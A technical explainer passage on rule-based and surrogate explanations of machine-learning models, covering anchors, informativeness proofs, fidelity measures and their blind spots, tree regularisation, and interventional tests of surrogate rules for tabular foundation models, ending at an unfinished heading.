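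Anchors adds whichever condition raises precision most, and this can fail badly. Suppose the model outputs 1 when exactly one of features 3 and 8 is "yes". Fixing only one of them leaves the precision at 50%, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. The greedy search therefore cannot distinguish feature 3 from an irrelevant one, and Blanc and colleagues note that it may add all d − 2 irrelevant features. They also note that beam search fails on similar examples.

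Their own algorithm chooses features by noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each feature is redrawn at random with a small probability p. If p is 0.2, each feature flips with probability 0.1. The output in the example changes when exactly one of the two relevant features flips, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Fixing feature 3 reduces this to 0.10, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 0.18. The algorithm therefore chooses one relevant feature at the first step and the other at the second.

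Each choice corresponds to one step down a large surrogate tree, but the algorithm computes only the path that x follows. Blanc and colleagues prove that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, it finds an explanation with an error of at most ε. The explanation's size is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and C, where C is the average number of features needed to determine an output with certainty. This limit does not depend on d, so adding irrelevant features does not raise it. The number of queries is also polynomial, but it grows with d.

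Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even roughly approximate the size of the shortest such explanation for every model and input. Blanc and colleagues avoid this obstacle by allowing failures on a few inputs and by comparing the explanation's size with an average over all inputs, rather than with the size of the shortest explanation for x.

The result is of little use for predicting the length of a real explanation. The proven limit on length grows with the 30th power of 1/ε, where ε is the error, so for an error of 10% it exceeds the number of features in any dataset. The proof also assumes independent, evenly distributed features, which loan applications do not have.

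The proof connects local and global explanations. If C is small, a tree whose depth is at most proportional to C²/ε⁹ copies the whole model with an error of at most ε. Under these assumptions, a model is therefore fairly simple if nearly all its predictions have short, exact explanations.

### What a reader can conclude from one rule

An applicant who receives a rule usually wants to know what the model would do in other cases, such as after a small rise in income. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* whether an explanation supports any conclusion about such cases beyond what the prediction already shows.

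Günther and colleagues represent the reader's prior knowledge as a class F of models that might be in use, such as all decision trees. After seeing the prediction for x, the reader can discard every model in F that gives x a different output, and after seeing the explanation, every model for which it would be false. They then draw a random sample of n inputs. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, it excludes at least one pattern of outputs on that sample that the models remaining after the prediction alone could produce.

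An explanation can be faithful without being informative. "The model approved you because it approved you" is faithful but excludes nothing. Informativeness is also a low bar, since an explanation only has to restrict the outputs in a tiny region around x. Günther and colleagues regard it as necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

For anchors, they assume that the reader knows the rule and its exact precision, and that the inputs have a positive density everywhere. They prove three results:

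- If the precision is strictly between 0 and 1 and the model may be a tree of any depth, the anchor is uninformative.
- If the reader knows that the tree has at most a certain depth, the anchor is informative.
- If the precision is exactly 1, the anchor is informative even for trees of any depth.

Suppose a model that uses only income approves an applicant with an income of 50, and the anchor is "if income is between 40 and 60, approve", with a precision of 95%. If incomes are spread evenly, the model refuses 5% of this range, a total width of 1. The applicant cannot conclude that the model would also approve an income of 47, because 47 could be among the refused incomes.

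If the model has only one split, we can conclude that it approves 47. The split must be at 41 or 59, because only then does the model approve 50 and refuse exactly 5% of the range, and in both cases it approves 47. The prediction for 50 alone would not have settled this, because the split could have been at 48.

If the model can have more splits, an anchor with 95% precision does not guarantee that the model approves an income of 47. A tree could refuse incomes between 46.9 and 47.1, which is 1% of the range, and between 59.2 and 60, which is another 4%. It would approve 50 and give the anchor a precision of exactly 95%, but it would refuse 47.

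The general proof uses the same construction. For any finite sample and any pattern of outputs on it, a deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each sampled point and give the box the desired output. The boxes can be small enough to barely affect the rule's precision, and the tree can offset this effect elsewhere. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so if fitting the sample uses all of them, none remain for this correction. If the precision is 1, the tree cannot place a box with the opposite output anywhere inside the rule's region.

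Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of non-overlapping imperfect anchors is still uninformative for trees of any depth. They similarly find that a counterfactual is always informative if it is the closest input to x with a different output, because every closer input must share x's output, but that an arbitrary counterfactual is uninformative for deep trees. Search methods such as LORE's are not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual.

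### Exact equality and agreement on a sample

Only a proof can show that a rule never fails or that a surrogate matches its model everywhere. How hard it is to prove a match depends on the kinds of model involved.

Checking whether two decision trees ever give different outputs is easy. An algorithm compares each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other, and the trees differ if any input can reach two leaves with different outputs. Two trees with 100 leaves each require 10,000 such comparisons. Vidal and Ferry contrast this with comparing a tree with a forest, which is NP-hard.

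*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) proves that finding the smallest single tree that makes the same predictions as a forest is hard. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". A forest can represent a list of k clauses with one small tree for each clause and k − 1 trees that always vote "false". The majority vote is then "true" only for an assignment that satisfies all k clauses. If no such assignment exists, the smallest tree that matches the forest is a single leaf labelled "false". A method that always found the smallest tree quickly could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

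The exact tree can also be very large. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), its depth is at most the sum of the depths of the trees in the forest, and some forests reach this limit. For 500 trees of depth 3, the limit is 1,500. A faster method also produces a tree that matches the forest everywhere, but not necessarily the smallest one. Such trees contain many regions that don't help classify real cases, and a surrogate that only has to match the forest on a sample can ignore them.

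Another option is to remove trees from the forest and reweight the rest without changing any prediction. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) shows that doing this optimally is NP-hard too, but gives a procedure for it. The procedure finds a smaller forest that agrees with the original on a finite set of inputs, then uses a solver to look for an input on which they differ. It adds any such input to the set and repeats until the solver proves that none exists, which means the two forests make the same predictions on every input.

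The procedure always ends, because the trees divide the space into finitely many regions and each counterexample comes from a new region. The number of regions is at most the product of the trees' leaf counts, which is about 1.1 billion for ten trees with eight leaves each. The procedure may stop long before it reaches that limit.

NP-hardness also describes the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one common type of optimisation problem a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. They also describe methods from 2026 that require the smaller forest to match the original only on plausible inputs, or only on those where the original is also confident. This allows smaller forests, but the proof no longer covers unusual applicants.

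### Whether worst-case results matter in practice

Günther and colleagues argue that their negative results hold for whole classes of models in common use. Even if no training algorithm would produce a tree with a tiny box of refusals around an income of 47, they argue, an applicant who knows nothing else about the model cannot rule out such strange cases. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for finding bugs or exploring data. They are concerned with settings such as credit or law, where people expect to be able to rely on an explanation. Their results cover only tabular data.

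The definition is also strict because it counts only what the reader can exclude with certainty. In the proof, the awkward tree depends on the sample. If the model is instead fixed before 100 new applicants who satisfy a 95% rule arrive at random, the probability that it refuses more than 15 of them is below 1 in 10,000. A lender can therefore use an imperfect anchor to predict what will happen on average, provided that new applicants come from the distribution on which the lender measured the precision. The lender still can't be certain of the outcome for a particular applicant with an income of 47. Günther and colleagues leave an extension to such probabilistic conclusions for future work.

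The distinction between limited and unlimited depth is also less sharp in practice than in the theorem. Every real forest is finite, and the forest of 500 small trees is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 1,500, so the result for limited depth formally covers it. But the proof excludes a pattern only when the sample is large enough to use up all the leaves, and this tree could have 2¹⁵⁰⁰ of them. The result may therefore be useful in practice for a model known to have three splits, but not for one known only to be finite.

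A limit on how quickly the model's score can change is often more useful. D has a score of 39, and the lender approves scores of at least 30. Suppose the lender tells D this and guarantees that one unit of income or debt changes the score by at most 2. D then knows that the model would approve anyone whose income and debt differ from D's by at most 4.5 units in total. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and for gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in each feature. They stress that the reader has to be told about the limit, because a model's simplicity does not make its explanations informative to someone who does not know the model is simple.

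Knowing the direction of each feature's effect can also be enough to guarantee an applicant's outcome, however deep the tree is. For example, say the anchor "if debt is at most 5 and income is at least 40, approve" has a precision of only 95%, with incomes spread evenly up to 70 and debts spread evenly from 0. The lender guarantees that more income or less debt never turns an approval into a refusal. If the model refused someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 4, it would also have to refuse everyone with an income between 40 and 50 and a debt between 4 and 5. They make up 10/150, or 6.7%, of the applicants who satisfy the rule, but the model refuses only 5% of those applicants, so it must approve the person with an income of 50 and a debt of 4.

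## How often extracted rules agree with the model, and what the score misses

Researchers measure fidelity, or how often the rules and the model agree, on test data because for most models nobody can prove that a short set of rules matches the model on every input. Scores above 90% are common, but their meaning depends on how many rules were needed and on which cases the rules and the model disagree.

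### Fidelity and the number of rules

In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) achieved perfect fidelity by converting neural networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units, into rules that match them on every input. The networks made yes/no predictions from categorical features only, so Lal and Mithal divided numerical features into three ranges. Like the exact trees described earlier, their method relies on the network reducing to a linear formula once the active units are known, but its rules list combinations of feature values instead of weighted sums. Together, the rules cover every input for which the network predicts "yes".

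They also shortened each list to the rules that apply to at least one training example, with "no" as the default answer when none of them applies. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree to the network's outputs for the training examples, a simplified version of TREPAN without its extra queries.

| Dataset | Rules in exact list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Fidelity of tree |
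|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Acceptable cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

On the income data, 4% of the rules were enough for 99.2% fidelity, but on the car data, dropping just 10% of the rules lowered fidelity by 5.5 points. Even the shortened income list is too long to read, and the exact list is seven times as long as a list of all the distinct "yes" cases in the training data.

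Much shorter explanations can also score well. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a three-level tree, which has at most eight rules, had 92.1% fidelity to a model made of many trees. A deeper tree would match more often but give longer rules. Ramon, Martens and colleagues varied the depth from one to five levels on nine datasets in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2021). Fidelity generally rose with depth, though on some datasets it barely changed. Larger sets of rules also tended to be less stable, using different features when the researchers resampled the training data.

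A better choice of conditions can both raise fidelity and reduce the number of rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) examines a linear model that sorts papers in a citation network by topic, using the words in each paper and in papers up to two links away. The proposed method, AXSGC, first calculates an abductive explanation for each paper in the network, here a set of word occurrences that guarantees the predicted topic. A decision tree then predicts the model's output from the words in this explanation and how many links from the paper they occur. Cavalcante and Rocha compared AXSGC with an earlier method, LogicXGNN, and limited both to trees with 12 levels.

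| Dataset | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

AXSGC's ten broadest rules covered 80% of the papers in Cora, compared with 35% for LogicXGNN's. But LogicXGNN's designers developed it to classify whole graphs and only sketched how to apply it to single nodes. AXSGC's conditions also refer to a paper's calculated explanation instead of its text, so applying the rules requires running the model first. Each explanation depends on the predicted topic, so the tree's inputs already contain information about the output it has to reproduce, which makes high fidelity easier to reach. The PubMed result needs particular caution because Cavalcante and Rocha also list 99.9% as the model's accuracy there, compared with 74.4% on Cora and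 61.7% on Citeseer. One of the two PubMed figures may be a copying error.

The best method also depends on the purpose. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods for explaining random forests on 67 datasets and in 11 simulations, and none came first on every criterion. SLIM, which builds a tree with a linear formula in each leaf, generally reproduced numerical predictions best. inTrees, a rule-extraction method, did best overall at classification, while ART, which builds a single new tree to represent the forest, gave the most compact explanations. Several methods failed or ran out of time on some datasets.

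### Agreement on the model's mistakes

Developers often want an explanation in order to find out why a model makes mistakes. Lal and Mithal therefore also calculated fidelity on only those test cases that the network got wrong:

| Dataset | Shortened list, all cases | Shortened list, network's errors | Tree, all cases | Tree, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
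| Contraception | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admissions | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Acceptable cars | 94.5% | 53.8% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

The car results are consistent with a test set of 346 cars, of which the network misclassified 13. The tree disagreed with the network on 17 cars, including 8 of those 13. Because there are only two possible outputs, the tree was right on those 8 and wrong on the other 9. Its accuracy was 96.0%, almost the same as the network's 96.2%. A developer who used the tree to investigate the network's 13 mistakes would find that it reproduces only 5 of them.

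Thirteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but fidelity was lower on the network's errors in all eight comparisons. Lal and Mithal explain that networks often make mistakes where training examples are scarce or misleading, and a tree fitted to those examples contains little information about how the network behaves there. The shortened lists have the same weakness because they leave out rules that no training example satisfies. The extra queries in the original TREPAN might have helped, but Lal and Mithal did not test them.

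### Agreement by chance

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 applicants. The surrogate "always refuse" agrees with it on those 95, so its fidelity is 95%. Another surrogate approves four of the five applicants the model approves, along with four the model refuses. Its fidelity is also 95%, but it contains far more information about who gets approved.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the surrogate kept its overall numbers of approvals and refusals but assigned them at random:

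kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For "always refuse", chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. The other surrogate refuses 92 applicants and approves 8, so its chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878 and its kappa is 0.072/0.122 = 0.59.

| Measure | "Always refuse" | Surrogate with eight approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 95% |
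| Fidelity on the model's approvals | 0% | 80% |
| Fidelity on the model's refusals | 100% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| F-score for approvals | 0 | 0.62 |

The F-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here precision is the share of the surrogate's approvals that match the model's (4/8), and recall is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate reproduces (4/5).

Ramon and colleagues found this problem in real data. One of their models picked out the roughly 4% of news posts that concerned atheism, so the rule "never atheism" would have had a fidelity of about 96%. The extracted tree reached 96.4%, but its F-score was only 0.33. Another model predicted which photographs on Flickr would be popular. The tree's fidelity was 63.2%, about the same as the rule "never popular" would have had, and its F-score was 0.008.

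The Flickr data had over 190,000 features, almost all of them zero for any given photograph, so no short rule could cover many cases. The low F-score exposed this problem. Ramon and colleagues addressed it by grouping related features and building the tree from these groups, which raised fidelity to 83.7% and the F-score to 0.78.

Researchers can also set a minimum for kappa. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.8, alongside a test that intervenes inside the model. The lender's two-part rule has a fidelity of 9/10 but would narrowly miss this threshold, because its kappa is 0.78.

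Kappa still depends on the mix of cases. If the model approved half of all applicants and the surrogate with eight approvals kept its fidelity of 80% on approvals and 96% on refusals, its kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.76. Reporting fidelity separately for each class avoids this dependence.

### Fidelity near the decision boundary

A surrogate's mistakes often cluster near the decision boundary, where they matter most to applicants. The ten-rule staircase described earlier matches the lender's formula for 95% of evenly spread applicants. It matches the formula for every applicant whose income is more than 4 units from the boundary. Its fidelity falls to 74% for applicants within 4 units and 62% for those within 2 units, and it approaches 50% as the band narrows further.

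The people in this band are the ones for whom a small change could alter the result. For an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 11.5, the income needed for approval is 50 under the staircase but 53 under the lender's formula.

One way to detect such differences is to compare counterfactuals, the changes that would switch each model's output. The online companion to *Unifying VXAI*, published by the German research centre DFKI, describes their similarity as a proxy for how closely two decision boundaries align. Fidelity averaged over all applicants could hide the difference between thresholds of 50 and 53 because most applicants are far from both.

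### Gaps between groups of people

Average fidelity can also hide poor explanations for a minority. If a surrogate matches the model on 95% of 80 people in one group and 75% of 20 people in another, its overall fidelity is 91%. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, propose two measures of such gaps:

- The maximum gap from average is overall fidelity minus fidelity for the worst-served group, which is 91 − 75 = 16 points here.
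- The mean gap between groups is the average difference over all pairs of groups, which is 95 − 75 = 20 points here.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias: Measuring the Fairness of Explanations* (2022) tested four explanation methods on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. The surrogates did not receive the protected attribute, sex or race. Fidelity gaps between groups reached 7%, and fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average. Training the surrogates with equal weight for each group, or with more weight where fidelity was low, often reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them. In a simulation, larger gaps could also make people's decisions less equally accurate across groups. A follow-up, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), also measures both the gap between groups and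 the shortfall from the average.

These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to check a model's fairness. Suppose a model approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, while its surrogate approves 50% and 30%. The surrogate increases the difference in approval rates from 10 percentage points to 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in this difference equals the difference between the groups' average errors, where an extra approval counts as +1 and a missing one as −1. Opposite errors cancel in these averages, so a surrogate can match the model's approval rate for a group and still have low fidelity for that group.

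A surrogate can also look much fairer than the unfair model it closely agrees with, as Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) showed in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. An auditor should therefore calculate approval rates from the model's own outputs.

### Changes in the data and lost predictive gains

A surrogate that works well on one population may fail on another. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the data by income. Eshbaugh then fitted a linear formula, which is a simpler surrogate than a set of rules, to the network's outputs. Because the outputs are numbers, Eshbaugh measured fidelity with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the average output.

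| Part of the data | Fidelity (R²) | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth by income | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Highest tenth by income | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Fidelity fell sharply for the lowest incomes. For the highest incomes, it was the same as for middle incomes, but the network's predictions were so much worse that the surrogate was more accurate than the network. The fidelity score therefore did not show that the network was unreliable there.

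A high-fidelity surrogate can also lose the predictive gains that justify using a complex model. Eshbaugh's network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear formula fitted directly to the data. The linear surrogate reproduced the network with a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² on the true costs was only 0.67.

Part of this shortfall apparently comes from the network. If the network's errors on the training data had no linear relationship with the inputs, fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs would produce the same formula as fitting it to the data. The surrogate seems to have copied a systematic error that the nonlinear part of the network offset.

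The same can happen with rules. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 cases and a simple baseline on 85. A surrogate that disagrees with the network on 5 cases could be right on anywhere from 85 to 95, so it might lose the network's whole advantage over the baseline. The accuracy of TREPAN's trees showed that this loss isn't inevitable. To check for it, developers have to measure the surrogate's accuracy as well as its agreement with the network.

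### Internal fidelity

According to DFKI, researchers typically measure internal fidelity by applying the same attribution method to both the surrogate and the model. The method scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Researchers then count how many of the top features the surrogate and the model share.

For the lender, this separates two rules that have the same ordinary fidelity. The district rule uses neither of the formula's top two features, while the rule about income and debt uses both.

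Shared features are still weak evidence that two models work the same way. For instance, a list of top features does not show that the rule about income and debt uses fixed thresholds while the formula does not. The result also depends on the attribution method, which could misrepresent one of the models.

Random forests allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can see which features the trees use. Mairhöfer and colleagues found that in classification simulations, MRT came closer than the other surrogates to the forest's use of features. MRT picks the existing tree most similar to the others. It was not the strongest method on the classification benchmarks, and a tree taken from a forest may be deep and may split on irrelevant features. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that similar predictions alone are not enough to explain a forest.

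Some surrogates use features that the model never receives. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, studied language models that had learned to score school essays from their text. They tried to reproduce the models' scores from 61 measurements of each essay, such as average sentence length and vocabulary.

Three linear surrogates, each based on a small number of combined features, had R² values from 0.26 to 0.86. A random forest of 100 trees had values from 0.81 to 0.95, even though it was the only surrogate Hemenway and Wolfe tested on new essays. They argue that researchers should establish a surrogate's fidelity before interpreting any of its features, because the features that are important in an inaccurate surrogate may be irrelevant to the model.

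The forest is too large to read, so Hemenway and Wolfe needed another explanation method to summarise it. For models that graded spelling and grammar conventions, only 12% to 18% of the top features' importance came from features that matched the official grading criteria. The models may reward the wrong things, or the 61 measurements may represent those criteria badly. They stress that the surrogates describe scoring behaviour and do not reveal the calculations inside the language models. Changing a model's internal numbers is a more direct way to study those calculations.

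### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

*Unifying VXAI* sorts the measures in 362 publications into 41 groups and finds no consensus on which to use for such questions. The measures can also contradict each other.

Suppose another lender approves anyone who has either a high income and low debt, or a guarantor and collateral. An applicant has all four. Two explanations of the approval each name two features:

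| Features named | Output with only these features | Output without these features |
|---|---|---|
| high income, low debt | approve | approve |
| high income, guarantor | refuse | refuse |

"High income, low debt" scores higher on sufficiency, which measures whether the named features are enough to preserve the output, while "high income, guarantor" scores higher on comprehensiveness, which measures whether removing them changes the output. Both measures describe the model correctly.

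*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with a third measure, infidelity, which compares the output changes an explanation predicts with those that occur.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of features could mean either that these features are enough for the output or that the output depends on them. An evaluator therefore has to decide how to interpret the explanation, which altered inputs to test and how to combine the results. They think these decisions should follow from what the explanation is for.

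Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that American creditors must send to applicants they refuse. The notice must state the principal reasons accurately, but the legal rules do not prescribe a method for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors that contribute most to the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notices and the legal rules for them justify some of the choices in this procedure and leave others open.

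The argument covers feature attributions and selected rationales (sets of features named as important) for single predictions, not rule sets for a whole model. A rule leaves less room for interpretation, because "if income is at least 50 and debt is at most 10, approve" means that meeting both conditions is enough for approval. A reader might still assume that the model refuses everyone else, but a local rule's precision doesn't measure whether it does.

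### Training models that small trees can copy

When no small tree fits a model well, better measures can reveal the problem but not fix it. Developers can instead change how they train the model. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) added a training penalty that favours networks a small decision tree can copy closely. They tested it on medical tasks, including sepsis and HIV treatment, and reported that the resulting models were easier for people to simulate and predicted no worse. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) address models that one tree fits badly by encouraging a separate small tree in each of several predefined regions.

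The penalty depends on the average number of conditions that an input passes through in the tree. This number has no simple formula, so training requires a second network to estimate it. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, replace it with penalties on the weights themselves. Training minimises

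prediction error + λ₁ × Σ |w| + λ₂ × Σ |wᵢ · wⱼ − [i = j]|.

The λ₁ term pushes individual weights towards zero. A unit with a single non-zero weight depends on one feature, so its boundary runs parallel to an axis and a tree can copy it with one condition. The lender's formula uses two features, so its boundary slopes. In the λ₂ term, wᵢ and wⱼ are the weight vectors of two units in the same layer, and the square bracket is 1 if they are the same unit and 0 otherwise. This term pushes the weight vectors of different units towards right angles with each other, so that the units do not all depend on the same feature.

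Schaaf and colleagues chose settings that preserved the networks' predictive performance. The extracted tree's fidelity rose from 81% to 92–97% on hospital readmission data, depending on how they calculated the λ₂ term. It rose from 89% to 94% on Titanic passenger data and stayed at 98% on mushroom data. Wu and colleagues' method took 30 to 70 times as long on the three datasets where Schaaf and colleagues could compare the two methods, but it worked better on an artificial problem with a curved boundary.

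The trees tended to become less consistent as the penalties grew stronger. In one test, Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks on the mushroom data from different random starting points and extracted a tree from each. With weak penalties, all ten trees agreed on every test case. With the strongest penalties, they agreed on 90% of cases in one version of the method and 53% in the other, even though each tree had a fidelity of at least 99% to its own network.

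Strong penalties can also make a tree too simple to be informative. One of the mushroom trees tested only whether a mushroom had no odour. Its fidelity was high because the penalty had simplified the network as well as the tree. If a small tree reproduces a network almost perfectly and predicts equally well, the developer could use the tree instead, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

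## Testing a surrogate by intervening inside the model

Two models can agree on every input and still calculate their outputs differently, so even perfect fidelity cannot show that a model works the way a rule describes. Suppose the lender has two versions of its software. Version 1 stores twice the applicant's debt, subtracts it from the income and approves if the result is at least 30. Version 2 stores the income the applicant needs, 30 plus twice the debt, and approves if the actual income is at least that high. For D, who has an income of 45 and a debt of 3, version 1 stores 6 and version 2 stores 36. Both approve D, and the two versions give every other applicant the same decision too.

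An analyst can tell the versions apart by changing the stored number. If the analyst overwrites it with 30 while the software processes D, version 1 calculates 45 − 30 = 15 and refuses, while version 2 compares 45 with 30 and still approves.

In a neural network, such an intervention can erase a component's output, replace it with an uninformative value, or replace it with the output the component produced for another input. Measures of internal fidelity based on feature importance could not distinguish the lender's two versions, because both depend on income and debt in exactly the same way.

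### Two rules for tabular foundation models

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (May 2026) combined output comparisons with interventions. A tabular foundation model is a network that can use the labelled rows of a new table as examples to classify the unlabelled rows, without further training. The researchers compared three such models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, on 49 classification datasets, and all three had an accuracy of about 86%.

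All three also use attention, a step in which the network assigns weights to the labelled rows and mixes their information in proportion to those weights. The researchers found that TabPFNv2 behaves like a weighted vote among these rows. Their rule adds up the attention weights for each class at layer 9 of 12 (counting from 0). If a new applicant's weights are 0.6 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.3 on I, the rule gives a repayment probability of 0.7, because A and B repaid and I did not.

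TabICLv2 behaves as if it compared the new row with one prototype per class. Each prototype is the average of the final internal vectors of all labelled rows in its class, so it need not match any actual row. The surrogate rule picks the class with the nearest prototype.

These rules can disagree. Suppose each row has a single internal number, with repaid loans at 0, 1 and 11 and defaults at 6, 7 and 8. For a new applicant at 10.5, a vote that gives most weight to the nearest row predicts repayment. The prototype rule predicts default, because 10.5 is closer to the default average of 7 than to the repaid average of 4.

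The researchers call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four criteria:

- its class probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's;
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's;
- its predicted classes agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8;
- it still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

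The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFNv2's. The researchers report that the vote met the joint criterion on 40 of the 49 datasets and that the prototype rule met it for TabICLv2 on 43. They got these counts by applying the first two criteria to each dataset. When they slightly raised or lowered both thresholds, the counts changed by only a few datasets.

Matching a model's outputs is weak evidence that a rule describes that model rather than another. The vote taken from TabPFNv2 predicted the same class as TabPFNv2 on 87.4% of test rows and the same class as TabICLv2 on 86.2%. The two models agree on 93.4% of rows, so a rule that matches one will usually match the other.

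The difference became clear when the researchers applied each rule to the other models' internal numbers:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of vote | Accuracy of class-mean prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

TabPFNv2 lost 33 points and TabICLv2 lost almost 40 when the researchers applied the wrong rule. The TabICLv2 figure depends partly on the choice of layer. When the researchers picked the best layer for each dataset, the vote on TabICLv2 lost 26 points.

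Making TabPFNv2's attention uniform at layer 9, so that every labelled row had the same weight, lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about what a model would achieve by always predicting the most common class. In TabICLv2, uniform attention in one layer or two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points on average.

### Where the two rules fail

For Mitra, the best rule was again a vote, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers did not count it as fully faithful because its accuracy was 4.5 points below Mitra's, but the vote's average gap for TabPFNv2 was larger, at 5.0 points. The vote meets the standard for faithfulness to TabPFNv2 only on datasets with fewer classes, where the gap is about 2 points. On ten-class datasets, the average correlation was 0.80, and it was as low as 0.71 on some sets of handwritten digits. The different verdicts on Mitra and TabPFNv2 therefore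 depend partly on how the researchers grouped the datasets.

No simple rule reproduced the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers. A linear formula fitted to the vectors in its final layer did worse than always predicting the average. Averaging the outcomes of the ten nearest rows in that layer gave a correlation of 0.87 with the model's predictions, so the layer still places similar cases together.

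The rules also misrepresent how certain the models are. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, but 20 for the vote and 46 for the class-mean prototypes. A rule's probabilities can correlate perfectly with the model's despite this problem, for example if the rule gives 0.55 whenever the model gives 0.95, and 0.45 whenever the model gives 0.05.

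*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* treats the rules as simple, testable descriptions of behaviour that can help predict failures, "not claims about internal computation". For example, flipping the labels of the most central rows should corrupt a vote, while replacing each value with its rank in the column should distort the distances to class averages. On 24 datasets, flipping labels lowered the scores of TabPFNv2 by 3.7 points and TabICLv2 by 3.3, and using ranks lowered them by 8.0 and 10.1. Both attacks lowered these models' scores more than those of an ordinary network trained on the same altered data. But each attack had about the same effect on both models, so the results do not help to decide which rule fits which model.

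### What a drop in accuracy can establish

The fall from 0.87 to 0.49 shows that TabPFNv2 needs selective attention at layer 9, but the model may do more with that attention than take a vote. In a smaller test on ten datasets, the researchers instead erased the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Accuracy fell to about 0.42, whichever layer they chose. They conclude that attention at layer 9 is necessary but not sufficient.

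The uniform-attention test also differs from the fourth criterion, which requires keeping the attention at layer 9 and making it uniform everywhere else. Removing a component tests whether the model needs it, but testing whether that component is enough by itself requires removing the others.

A component can matter even if intervening on it causes only a small drop in performance, because other components may compensate. Making attention uniform in one or two layers of TabICLv2 barely reduced its performance, but doing so in all twelve reduced it by 29 points.

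A large drop in accuracy does not prove that the erased component held the missing information. Erasing the part of TabICLv2 that condenses each row into a vector lowered accuracy by 28 points, but a new linear classifier trained on the damaged vectors reached 75% accuracy, compared with 81% on intact ones. Most of the class information had survived, but the later layers could no longer use it.

Copying internal states from an intact run can be just as inconclusive. Shuffling the training labels lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy to 0.50, and restoring the intact state at layer 0, 5 or 9 brought it back to 0.87 in each case. Each copied state contained everything the later layers needed, so the test could not identify a single layer as the source of the prediction.

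### Whether the labels affect the weights

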